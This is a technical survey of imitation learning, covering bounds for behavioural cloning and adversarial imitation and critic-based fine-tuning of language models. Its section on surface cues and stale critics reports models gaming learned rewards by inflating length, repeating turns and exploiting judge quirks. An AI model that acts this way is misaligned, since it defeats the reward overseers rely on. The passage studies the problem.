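Matching the expert's state-action frequencies can even lead a learner to take wrong actions in states where the recordings show the right one. Xu and colleagues give an example with two states. Each run starts in either state with equal probability and stays there. The expert's action earns a reward of 1 and the other action earns 0. Suppose four of ten recordings start in the first state and six in the second. A perfect copy of the expert differs from the recorded frequencies by 0.1 in each state, or 0.2 in total. A learner that takes the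 wrong action 20% of the time in the first state also differs by 0.2. Its correct actions there match the recorded 0.4, but its wrong actions add a difference of 0.1, and the second state adds another 0.1. The objective therefore scores both equally, although the imperfect learner earns 0.1 less reward per step on average. Behavioural cloning copies the expert perfectly once the recordings include both states.

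Xu and colleagues proved that in tasks made of isolated states like these, the gap can be of order H√(|S|/N) if the learner chooses at random among equally good solutions. This is also the largest gap TV-AIL can have in any finite task, up to constants.

Random transitions can do more harm than a tie. In the original three-state example, suppose that a1 reaches s1 only 80% of the time and otherwise leads to s2. The expert always takes a1, for a return of 7.2. If only six of ten recordings reach s1 (luck this bad or worse occurs about one time in eight), the matching learner fits them best by taking a1 only 75% of the time, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Its return is then 5.4. Behavioural cloning would need only one recording to learn to always take a1.

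Distribution matching relies on estimated frequencies, whose error shrinks like 1/√N in the number of demonstrations N. In a finite task with a deterministic expert, a cloned policy can go wrong only in states that no demonstration contains, and the chance of meeting one shrinks like 1/N.

### Lower bounds on demonstrations

Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020 that without knowledge of the transitions, no method can guarantee a gap smaller than order |S|H²/N when the reward at each step can be as high as 1. This holds even if the learner can ask the expert what to do during its N runs. Cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic, so it is optimal in the worst case.

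The hard task has one common state, one bad state, and |S|−2 rare states that each turn up with probability 1/(N+1) at each step. The expert's action draws the next state afresh, and any other action leads permanently to the bad state. The expert's action in a rare state can differ from step to step, so seeing it at one step doesn't help the learner at another. With 20 states and 1,000 demonstrations, a given rare state has a 37% chance of never appearing at a given step, so the learner has no demonstration to follow at about 0.7% of steps. If it guesses between two actions, it chooses wrongly at about 0.33% of steps, and over 100 steps it loses about 15 of a possible reward of 100. The loss grows with the square of H for the same reason as in the earlier bound for cloning.

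This hard task meets Xu and colleagues' conditions, so TV-AIL with known transitions loses at most an amount of order 1 on it. It is the clearest case of practice replacing demonstrations.

Known transitions do not remove the dependence on H in every task. For this setting, Rajaraman and colleagues proposed MIMIC-MD, a hybrid of the two approaches. It splits the recordings in half, copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half, and uses the second half to match distributions only along runs that reach a state missing from the first. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) explain why this helps in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*. Matching distributions over all runs has an error of order √(|S|/N) per step. But the learner can compute the frequencies along fully demonstrated runs from the known transitions, without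 sampling error, so it only has to estimate the rest from recordings. Only about |S|t/N of the expert's runs have met a missing state by step t, which reduces the error at that step to order √(|S|/N) × √(|S|t/N) = |S|√t/N. Summed over the run, this gives an error of order |S|H^(3/2)/N.

They also proved that no method can beat H^(3/2)/N when a task has three or more states. In their example, a run reaches a certain state with probability about 1/N at each step, and there the expert chooses between a state that gives reward at every later step and one that never does. The expert's choice can differ from step to step, and the demonstrations don't show it for a constant fraction of the steps. The unknown choices add up like a random walk, so after H steps the uncertainty in the expert's reward per step is of order √H/N, and over the whole run it is of order H^(3/2)/N. If the expert is also optimal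 for the true reward, a specially designed policy reduces the loss on this task to order H/N, up to logarithmic factors. Without knowledge of the transitions, an optimal expert does not help in the worst case.

### How cloning can escape the horizon penalty

Rajaraman and colleagues let the expert's policy change arbitrarily from one step to the next. Foster and colleagues studied the case where it does not. For deterministic policies, the core of their result can be derived in a few lines.

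A candidate policy disagrees with the expert on a run if it would choose a different action at any step. A candidate that disagrees on a share η of all the expert's runs matches the expert on N recorded runs with probability (1−η)^N, which is at most e^(−ηN). If there are |Π| candidates, then with probability at least 1−δ, every candidate that matches the expert on all N recorded runs disagrees on a share of at most log(|Π|/δ)/N of all the expert's runs.

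This share is the same whichever policy is acting, because the two follow the same path until their first disagreement. The learner loses at most the whole reward R on the runs with a disagreement, and nothing on the rest, so

return gap ≤ R · log(|Π|/δ) / N

The horizon H does not appear in the bound. The older analysis bounded the average error per step and then multiplied by H, assuming the errors might fall in separate runs.

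Foster and colleagues extended this to stochastic policies by training with the logarithmic loss. The transition probabilities do not depend on the policy, so minimising the summed −log π(a|s) also maximises the probability of the complete recorded runs. Standard results on maximum likelihood then bound the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's and the clone's distributions over runs, Σ(√P − √Q)², by 2·log(|Π|/δ)/N. The return gap against a deterministic expert is at most 4R times this squared distance. The result applies to the way most practitioners already train clones.

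The result holds if the policy class contains the expert, the total reward is at most R, and the size of the class does not grow with the number of steps, H. The last condition is plausible for a network that uses the same weights at every step. If each step can give a reward of 1, R equals H, and the gap to the expert grows linearly with H instead of quadratically. With 20 states and two actions, there are 2^20 policies that stay the same throughout the run, and the formula requires 169 demonstrations to bring the gap below 10% of the maximum reward with 95% confidence. If the policy may change at each of 1,000 steps, there are 2^20,000 policies, and the formula requires about 139,000 demonstrations.

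The next table compares the methods on a task with S = 20 states, A = 2 actions and 100 steps, where the total reward is at most 1. The figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Method | Order of N | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, a separate policy for each step | HS/ε | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| TV-AIL, any task | S/ε² | 2,000 | 200,000 |
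| MIMIC-MD | √H·S/ε | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Cloning, one policy for all steps | S·log A/ε | 139 | 1,386 |
| TV-AIL, mistakes lead to bad states for good | at most 1 once ε is above 1/H | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for cloning with one policy assumes that the expert's behaviour does not change with time, so part of that method's advantage comes from this assumption.

Foster and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on the order of H/N in general when the reward at each step can be as large as 1. Their hard task has two states, two actions and two candidate policies. The bound holds even if the learner knows the transitions, can query the expert, and can recover from any mistake while losing only one step's reward, so a method that uses a critic cannot beat behavioural cloning in this setting.

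A stochastic expert is harder to imitate. With N demonstrations, the gap between the expert's return and the learner's is of order √(σ²·log|Π|/N), where σ² is the variance in return that comes from the expert's own choices. If each of the H steps can give a reward of 1, σ² can be as large as H², so N has to grow like H² to keep the gap fixed. A matching lower bound applies even to methods that can query the expert. If no single action can raise or lower the expert's later return by more than a constant, σ² is at most of order H, and N only has to grow linearly in H.

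Rajaraman and colleagues proved that cloning from N demonstrations has an error of order 1/N, up to a logarithmic factor, even when the expert's actions are random. Their bound applies to the average gap over many datasets. A clone that copies recorded frequencies does better than the expert on some datasets and worse on others, and these errors cancel on average. The bound is therefore consistent with Foster and colleagues' result that the gap on a single dataset is not guaranteed to shrink that fast, even with constant probability.

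In these experiments, the clones had the same network architecture as the expert, and rewards were rescaled so that the expert's total did not depend on the run length H. On the robot Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, the gap between expert and clone stayed flat or fell slightly as runs grew longer. It rose with length on a task of closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, because longer sequences need a more complex policy.

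In Xu and colleagues' Hopper experiment, by contrast, cloning's gap per step rose from 0.03 at 100 steps to 3.1 at 2,000. This can be consistent with the theorem, because with one recording log|Π|/N is far above 1 for any neural network, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. A poorly fitted policy also has more chances to fall in a longer run.

### Bounds that shrink with the variance of the return

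For large state spaces, the number of demonstrations needed depends on the sizes of the function classes instead of the number of states. Behavioural cloning picks a policy from a class Π. An adversarial learner picks a reward from a class R and a transition model from a class P, then computes the policy. Li and colleagues propose MB-AIL, a model-based method that trains its policy on the most favourable model that fits its practice data. They argue that only the choice of reward needs expert demonstrations, and that practice can supply the data for the rest.

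The comparison with earlier work puts every result on a scale where the total reward is at most 1. In the table, Π, R, P and Q stand for the numbers of candidate policies, rewards, transition models and action-value functions. The factor d measures how much practice a model needs before its predictions in new situations become reliable.

| Method | Expert | Demonstrations | Practice runs |
|---|---|---|---|
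| Log-loss cloning | deterministic | log Π / ε | none |
| Log-loss cloning | any | σE²·log Π / ε² | none |
| OPT-AIL, without a model | any | log R / ε² | H²·d·log(RQ) / ε² |
| MB-AIL | any | σE²·log R / ε² | σ²·d·log P / ε² |
| Lower bound for any method | any | σE² / ε² | σ²·(log P)²·e^(−N) / ε² |

σE² is the variance of the expert's return, and σ² is the largest variance any policy in the class can have. For MB-AIL, σE² includes the randomness of the environment, whereas for cloning it includes only the randomness in the expert's choices. Neither MB-AIL bound depends on H, apart from logarithms. As the variances shrink, a smaller term of order 1/ε remains. Part of the practice requirement stays at 1/ε² even in a fully deterministic system, because the critic is trained with a no-regret method.

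For finite tasks, their comparison lists the rates for cloning and TV-AIL given above, and adds MB-TAIL, a method that learns the transitions by practising. It matches MIMIC-MD's √H·S/ε demonstrations and needs about H·S²·A/ε² practice runs. For the task with 20 states, 100 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 8 million. (A footnote in the paper ties the S/ε² for TV-AIL to tasks where mistakes lead to bad states for good. In fact it is TV-AIL's rate for the worst case over all finite tasks.)

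If the expert is stochastic and the environment is deterministic, the numbers of demonstrations that cloning and MB-AIL need differ only in that cloning's depends on log Π and MB-AIL's on log R. A simple reward can explain complicated behaviour, in which case MB-AIL needs fewer demonstrations. With only one candidate reward, it needs none, because the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. If the expert is deterministic and the environment is stochastic, cloning needs log Π/ε demonstrations and MB-AIL needs σE²·log R/ε². MB-AIL then needs fewer only if log R is below (ε/σE²)·log Π. With σE² = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, log R would have to be less than a tenth of log Π, and a smaller ε makes the condition harder to meet. The learner that imitated bad luck in the three-state example shows the same weakness.

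Li and colleagues describe MB-AIL as optimal in its use of interaction with the environment when demonstrations are few, but their lower bound supports this only weakly. The bound contains a factor of e^(−N), where N is the number of demonstrations, because demonstrations also carry information about the transitions. Ten demonstrations cut the bound by a factor of 22,000. By the same theorem, every method needs on the order of σE²/ε² demonstrations, and with that many, the lower bound on interaction no longer grows as ε shrinks.

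The experiments used 64 expert runs per task and three seeds. The table shows average returns.

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

MB-AIL reached its best performance after about 60,000 environment steps on Hopper, 120,000 on Walker2d and 90,000 on Humanoid. OPT-AIL needed two to four times as many. The methods differed most on Humanoid, where behavioural cloning failed even with 64 expert demonstrations. Satisfying Foster and colleagues' theoretical conditions on the policy class therefore does not guarantee success with a realistic amount of data.

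Li and colleagues also tested the claim that rewards are simpler than policies. Halving the width of the reward network, or removing one of its two layers, reduced the return by about 1%. Cutting the policy network from 1,024 units per layer to 256 reduced the return from 4,170 to 705. These results fit the claim, but a network may need to be large to train successfully even if the policy it learns is simple. The researchers kept the number of demonstrations fixed, so they did not measure whether a simpler class needs fewer.

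### A critic can amount to maximum likelihood

Cloning and adversarial imitation look like different principles, but with an entropy bonus they are closely related. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied min-max inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward r that minimises

J*(r) − (average total reward of the recordings under r)

where J*(r) is the best achievable return plus β times the entropy of the policy. Each reward has exactly one best policy, which takes an action with probability exp((Q−V)/β). Q and V are the values of the action and of the state, including future bonuses. Taking logarithms and adding up over a run gives

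−β Σ log π(a|s) = J*(r) − Σ r(s,a) + luck

The luck term adds up, over the steps of a run, how much better each next state was than the average possible next state. It averages zero over the expert's runs, so with unlimited data the critic's objective is β times the log loss of cloning, restricted to policies that are best for some reward in the class. With deterministic transitions, the luck term is zero on every run, so the same holds for any finite dataset.

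The three-state example confirms this. Suppose β = 1, the reward for reaching s1 is θ, and eight of ten recordings show a1. The best policy takes a1 with probability e^θ/(1+e^θ). Both objectives equal log(1+e^θ) − 0.8θ, which is smallest at θ = log 4, where the learner takes a1 80% of the time.

Suppose again that the expert always takes a1, that a1 reaches s1 only 80% of the time, and that six of ten recordings reach s1. The critic's objective leads to a policy that takes a1 75% of the time, as total variation did. Maximum likelihood uses the recorded actions, so it pushes the probability towards 1. But avoiding the error from chance transitions can make optimisation harder, because maximum likelihood over rewards is not always a convex problem in random environments, whereas the min-max version remains convex for linear rewards.

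Conversely, cloning any policy class is the same as min-max inverse reinforcement learning with the rewards β·log π(a|s), for any dataset and any transitions. Xu and colleagues took the starting critic from this family of rewards in their work on pretraining.

For rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the KL divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over runs approaches the lowest value the class allows at a rate of 1/N. Earlier analyses had given a rate of 1/√N and a quadratic dependence on the horizon. The new rate is faster because the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so sampling noise of order 1/√N moves the solution by about that much and raises the loss by about its square. In the example with one unknown θ, 100 recordings leave an expected KL divergence of about 0.005. The squared error in the reward's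 weights also falls like 1/N, when each direction is weighted by how strongly it affects the loss. A lower bound matches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for deterministic environments in which the class contains the expert's reward.

By Foster and colleagues' bound for random experts, a KL divergence of order 1/N gives a return gap of order σ/√N, not 1/N. This agrees with the σE²/ε² demonstrations in the table. The faster analysis therefore does not give the critic a better rate than cloning. The critic can still benefit from a smaller class, because its bound depends on the reward's features rather than on the size of a policy network.

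### When practice saves demonstrations

The case for using a critic is strongest when mistakes have visible and lasting consequences, as in walking, and there are few demonstrations. In the 20-state task with runs of 100 steps, TV-AIL's guarantee for such tasks is better than the guarantee for cloning with a separate policy per step until the number of demonstrations, N, is on the order of |S|H⁴, or 2 billion. Compared with cloning that uses one policy for all steps, TV-AIL's guarantee stops being better at a far smaller N.

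When no policy in the class matches the expert, some error remains however many demonstrations are available. Interaction may also help reduce this error, but Foster and colleagues leave open by how much.

In one example, interaction with the expert helps for a reason unrelated to the horizon. The task has two steps. The expert's first action follows a complicated random rule, and its second action can correct any first action. Behavioural cloning restricted to the policy class needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the complexity of the rule. DAgger needs only a handful of runs, because it can ignore the rule and learn the correction. However, DAgger requires an expert who will answer questions, and a critic cannot replace that expert.

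A critic does little to reduce the number of demonstrations needed when the expert is deterministic, the same policy is used at every step and the environment is noisy. Cloning then learns directly from the expert's actions, while a matching method needs demonstrations to average out the noise. MIMIC-MD, a hybrid of the two, is a possible compromise for these tasks. Rajaraman and colleagues conjecture that ordinary distribution matching cannot reach MIMIC-MD's rate, because it can still choose actions that differ from the demonstrated ones.

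## Matching expert text with language models

A language model is also a policy that, given a prompt, writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often want its responses to resemble those of a person or a stronger model. If the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, this is a one-step imitation problem. The reference responses are the expert demonstrations, and the critic f(x,y) scores a response y to a prompt x.

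### An imitation problem with one step

The expert and the learner answer the same prompts, so the objective compares only their responses:

min over π, max over f in F, of E_x[ E_expert[f(x,y)] − E_π[f(x,y′)] ]

Here E_x averages over prompts, y is a reference response and y′ is one that the learner wrote.

Much of the earlier machinery becomes simpler. There is no discounting and the effective horizon is 1, so for a reward in F the return gap is at most the distance itself. The learner cannot change which prompts it meets, so the two distributions differ only in their responses. Fresh learner data requires only sampling from the model. For a fixed critic, the exponential update from the training loop now gives the best policy in one step. With a penalty of β times the KL divergence from a reference model π_ref, that policy is

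π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(f(x,y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to".

When a whole response is treated as one action, the model can still stray from the expert at any token within it. If it strays with probability 0.1% at each token, about 39% of its 500-token responses will contain at least one such error.

Adding a token to a text is a deterministic transition, and in deterministic environments min-max training is closely tied to maximum likelihood. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual name for behavioural cloning of a language model, already maximises likelihood. A critic therefore has to add something to SFT, such as a narrower notion of which differences from the expert text matter, or a way to train reasoning that the reference texts do not show.

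### Self-play fine-tuning

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which starts from an IPM. The critic maximises the average of f(x,y) − f(x,y′), where y is a reference and y′ comes from the current model p_t. Without a limit on f, this objective has no upper bound, and training would push the critic's scores for the model's responses towards minus infinity. SPIN therefore minimises a convex, decreasing loss of the difference, ℓ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), which barely falls further once the difference is large.

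SPIN also removes the critic as a separate network:

1. For a fixed critic, the best next model under a KL penalty of strength λ is proportional to p_t · exp(f/λ), by the formula above.
2. This distribution may not match any setting θ of the model's weights. SPIN allows only critics for which it does, namely f = λ log(p_θ/p_t).
3. Substituting this f into step 1 gives p_θ. The weights that define the best critic also define the next model, so one minimisation finds both.

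The loss is

L(θ) = E[ ℓ( λ log(p_θ(y|x)/p_t(y|x)) − λ log(p_θ(y′|x)/p_t(y′|x)) ) ]

With this ℓ, SPIN's objective has nearly the same form as that of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. SPIN always treats the reference as the better response.

The logistic loss takes SPIN away from the IPM family. With no restriction on f, the best critic is log(p_data/p_t) plus a constant, where p_data is the distribution of the references. This is a density ratio, like the one a GAIL classifier estimates. Setting it equal to λ log(p_θ/p_t) gives the update that Chen and colleagues prove:

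p_{t+1} ∝ p_t · (p_data/p_t)^(1/λ)

For example, let s0 be a prompt with a1 and a2 as its only responses. The reference response is a1 80% of the time, and the model writes a1 50% of the time. With λ = 2, the next three models write a1 67%, 74% and 77% of the time. With λ = 1, the first update reaches the 80% target. With λ = ½, the model jumps to 94%, falls back to 50% and repeats the cycle. The SPIN paper recommends a larger λ near the target for stability.

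Training stops when the model matches the references. If p_t = p_data, y and y′ come from the same distribution, so the quantity inside ℓ has mean zero for any θ. Because ℓ is convex, the loss cannot fall below ℓ(0), which the current weights already achieve. If the distributions differ and some weights reproduce p_data, the loss can still fall for a suitable λ. With one reference per prompt, however, matching the dataset exactly would mean memorising it.

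Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT on 200,000 dialogues. For SPIN, they used 50,000 of the prompts from those dialogues. Over four rounds, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points and the second added 1.32. More epochs of SFT added at most 1 point, and DPO with about 62,000 preference pairs roughly matched SPIN's first round. The paper describes the references as human text, but OpenAI's models had written the dialogues, so the experiment was in effect distillation from a stronger model. A fixed set of references also limits how well the method can perform. The results are now mainly of historical interest.

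### Few-shot guidance for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, the model gets no signal from that problem. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) introduces FEST, a method that adds 128 randomly chosen worked solutions as a second source of guidance.

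Their derivation starts from a Wasserstein-style game between critic and policy. Because the linear objective is unbounded, they apply g(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)) to the difference between the critic's two averages for each prompt. The formula for the best policy lets them replace the critic f with β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels. They then move g inside the averages, and because g is concave, Jensen's inequality makes the resulting loss an upper bound on the loss before this step.

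The result has the same form as SPIN's loss, which applies ℓ to individual pairs from the start. The new derivation connects this loss on pairs to a game on averages. It is only inspired by the Wasserstein distance, because it never imposes a Lipschitz limit on the critic.

FEST samples new responses at every step, whereas SPIN samples once per round. Each gradient step raises the probability of the worked solution and lowers that of the model's own attempt, both with weight β/(1 + e^(βΔ)), where Δ is how much more the log-probability of the solution has risen than that of the attempt. The weight shrinks as the model fits the solution, which limits overfitting. Δ is large for long solutions, so β must be small. At Δ = 100, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the weight about 600 times larger.

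Yan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model for 600 steps on about 46,000 problems that came with only their answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the problems with answers | 39.8% |
| The same, also on the 128 extra problems | 40.6% |
| The same, plus SFT on the 128 solutions with a decaying weight | 39.9% |
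| FEST with the DPO-type loss | 42.0% |
| FEST with token-level clipping of the negative part | 42.4% |

The SFT row suggests that the negative examples from the model's own attempts matter. The gain over plain reinforcement learning is 2.2 to 2.6 points here, but only 1.4 to 2.0 points with three other sets of worked solutions. The reported spread of about 1.2 points comes from sampling answers repeatedly, so it does not measure variation between training runs. SFT and SPIN on the 128 solutions alone overfitted so fast that the researchers stopped those runs early.

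### Distillation with a separate critic

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its text alone. Their method, GAD, trains a separate critic D, which starts as a copy of the student with an extra output for the score. For each prompt, the critic minimises ℓ( D(teacher's response) − D(student's response) ), where ℓ is the same logistic loss as in SPIN. The student's reward is D's score for its own response.

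The student learns by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Adding the same constant to the critic's score for every response to a prompt therefore has no effect, whereas a constant added to the reward can affect learning in control tasks that can end early.

Ye and colleagues trained on 200,000 prompts. In the first epoch, they trained the student with SFT and warmed up the critic alongside it, then ran two adversarial epochs. When they skipped the critic's warm-up, GPT-4o scored a 7-billion-parameter student at 49.0, compared with 50.8 for the full method and 49.2 for SFT alone.

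The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after SFT and 52.1 after GAD. In almost all comparisons, human raters also preferred GAD's responses more than half the time. But the teacher scored 51.7, less than the GAD student, so the score does not measure how closely a student imitates the teacher. The GAD student's responses averaged 439 tokens, against 329 for the teacher and 319 for the SFT student, and GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail when scoring. Length may therefore explain part of the gain, and SFT matched the teacher's length much better than GAD did.

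### Learning to reason from answers alone

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but expert data often contain only the answer. The likelihood of an answer is then a sum over every reasoning text that could lead to it, and this sum has far too many terms to compute.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a critic to avoid the sum. It substitutes the best-policy formula into the likelihood and differentiates with respect to the critic's parameters. The resulting gradient is the critic's average gradient on expert answers minus its average gradient on the policy's answers, with the difference multiplied by 1/β. This is the critic step for an IPM, and it needs only samples of the policy's answers.

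Their method, RARO, uses one language model as both policy and critic. The critic reasons about an expert answer and a policy answer side by side, then picks the expert's or declares a tie. The critic is rewarded when it picks correctly, the policy is rewarded when the critic picks wrongly, and both get a partial reward for a tie. A critic that sees one answer at a time can only guess once the policy matches the expert, which makes the rewards noisy. On mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RARO reached 41.3% accuracy, compared with 36.9% without the side-by-side comparison, 38.6% without ties and 35.4% without a store of old answers for the critic to revisit.

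*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate judge whose input is a single answer without the reasoning. The reward is the judge's probability that the answer is a reference. To keep the judge from becoming too strong, training skips the judge's updates when its recent accuracy exceeds a threshold.

On four-digit multiplication, training with judges of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters matched reinforcement learning with a verifier. On a task of writing arithmetic expressions in code, training with a 32-billion-parameter judge outperformed training with a verifier after 4,000 steps. The runs with a judge lasted longer than those with a verifier, so these results do not show that the two methods are equally efficient.

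Larger judges helped here, but in the distillation experiments a critic of more than twice the size lowered a 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. One possible reason is that a larger judge can check a product more accurately, while a larger critic of chat responses may just find more stylistic differences.

### Surface cues and stale critics

Length, formatting and favourite phrases are easy ways to tell two sources of text apart. Reward hacking means raising a learned reward without improving what it is meant to measure, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting style, particularly length, as its most common form.

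*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) made this easy to observe by restricting the critic to eight features: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another model, topic proportions, and response length. The critic is a logistic classifier on the features, their squares and their products, and its first fit gave higher scores to longer responses.

The researchers then trained an SFT model twice, once with this critic frozen and once with the critic refitted regularly. With the frozen critic, mean response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the critic ranked a demonstration above a learner's response only about 8% of the time. With refitting, length stayed near 648 tokens and the critic's ranking was close to chance. A frozen critic keeps rewarding length however far the learner overshoots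 the expert, while a refitted critic can start to penalize it.

A language-model judge preferred the refitted version's responses to the original model's 85.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the frozen version. Without the length feature, the rates were 84.6% and 83.7%. The damage from freezing the critic therefore came mostly from the length feature, which the model could exploit. Ye and colleagues found the same problem with a neural critic. After about 300 steps against a frozen critic, their student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens.

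Blocking one cue by hand may only lead the model to exploit another. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model trained against a fixed judge wrote overlong replies, repeated earlier turns and used parentheses to offer several lines at once. A length-based reward led to other exploits. The exploits worked less well on a stronger judge, which is consistent with the argument for larger critics.

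*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* changes the critic's training labels instead. It labels the learner's reasoning as positive when the final answer matches the expert's, and adds expert reasoning with deliberate errors as negative examples. Both classes then contain writing in the expert's style and the learner's. But comparing final answers is much the same as using a verifier, so the method suits only tasks with short, comparable answers.

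Bou and colleagues argue that surface cues become less useful to the judge as the learner matches them, so the judge has to rely on deeper differences. Their best evidence comes from tasks whose answers are numbers, expressions or formulas, where style can vary little. They also trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals, and scientists found these harder to distinguish from real ones than abstracts by leading commercial models. This shows successful imitation but doesn't measure the quality of the proposed research.

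### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

*SODA* (2026) calls SFT on a teacher's text simple, stable and the default baseline. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) argues for learning a reward because the error of behavior cloning can grow quadratically with the horizon. This argument is weak for language models, which use the same weights for every token and are trained with a logarithmic loss. Foster and colleagues showed that the quadratic penalty disappears under these conditions if the model class contains the expert.

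The experimental results depend on what the references contain.

| Experiment | Measure | SFT | Critic | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, arithmetic puzzles | Accuracy | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Cai and colleagues, mathematics, 7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Wiliński and colleagues, 500 demonstrations | Wins against the original model | 57.9% | 64.6% | – |
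| Wiliński and colleagues, 4,000 demonstrations | Wins against the original model | 79.0% | 72.1% | – |

In the first two rows, the references contain no reasoning, so SFT teaches the model to answer without reasoning. On the mathematics problems, SFT did slightly worse than the untrained model, which scored 44.2%. In the last two rows, the references are complete responses, and SFT performs best once there are enough of them.

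The two methods also work well together. Starting from the SFT model with 4,000 demonstrations, Wiliński and colleagues reached the 85.8% win rate reported above, against 82.0% for DPO from the same starting point. But the MMD between the learner's features and those of the demonstrations grew during the runs that started from SFT, so the higher win rate is not evidence of closer imitation.
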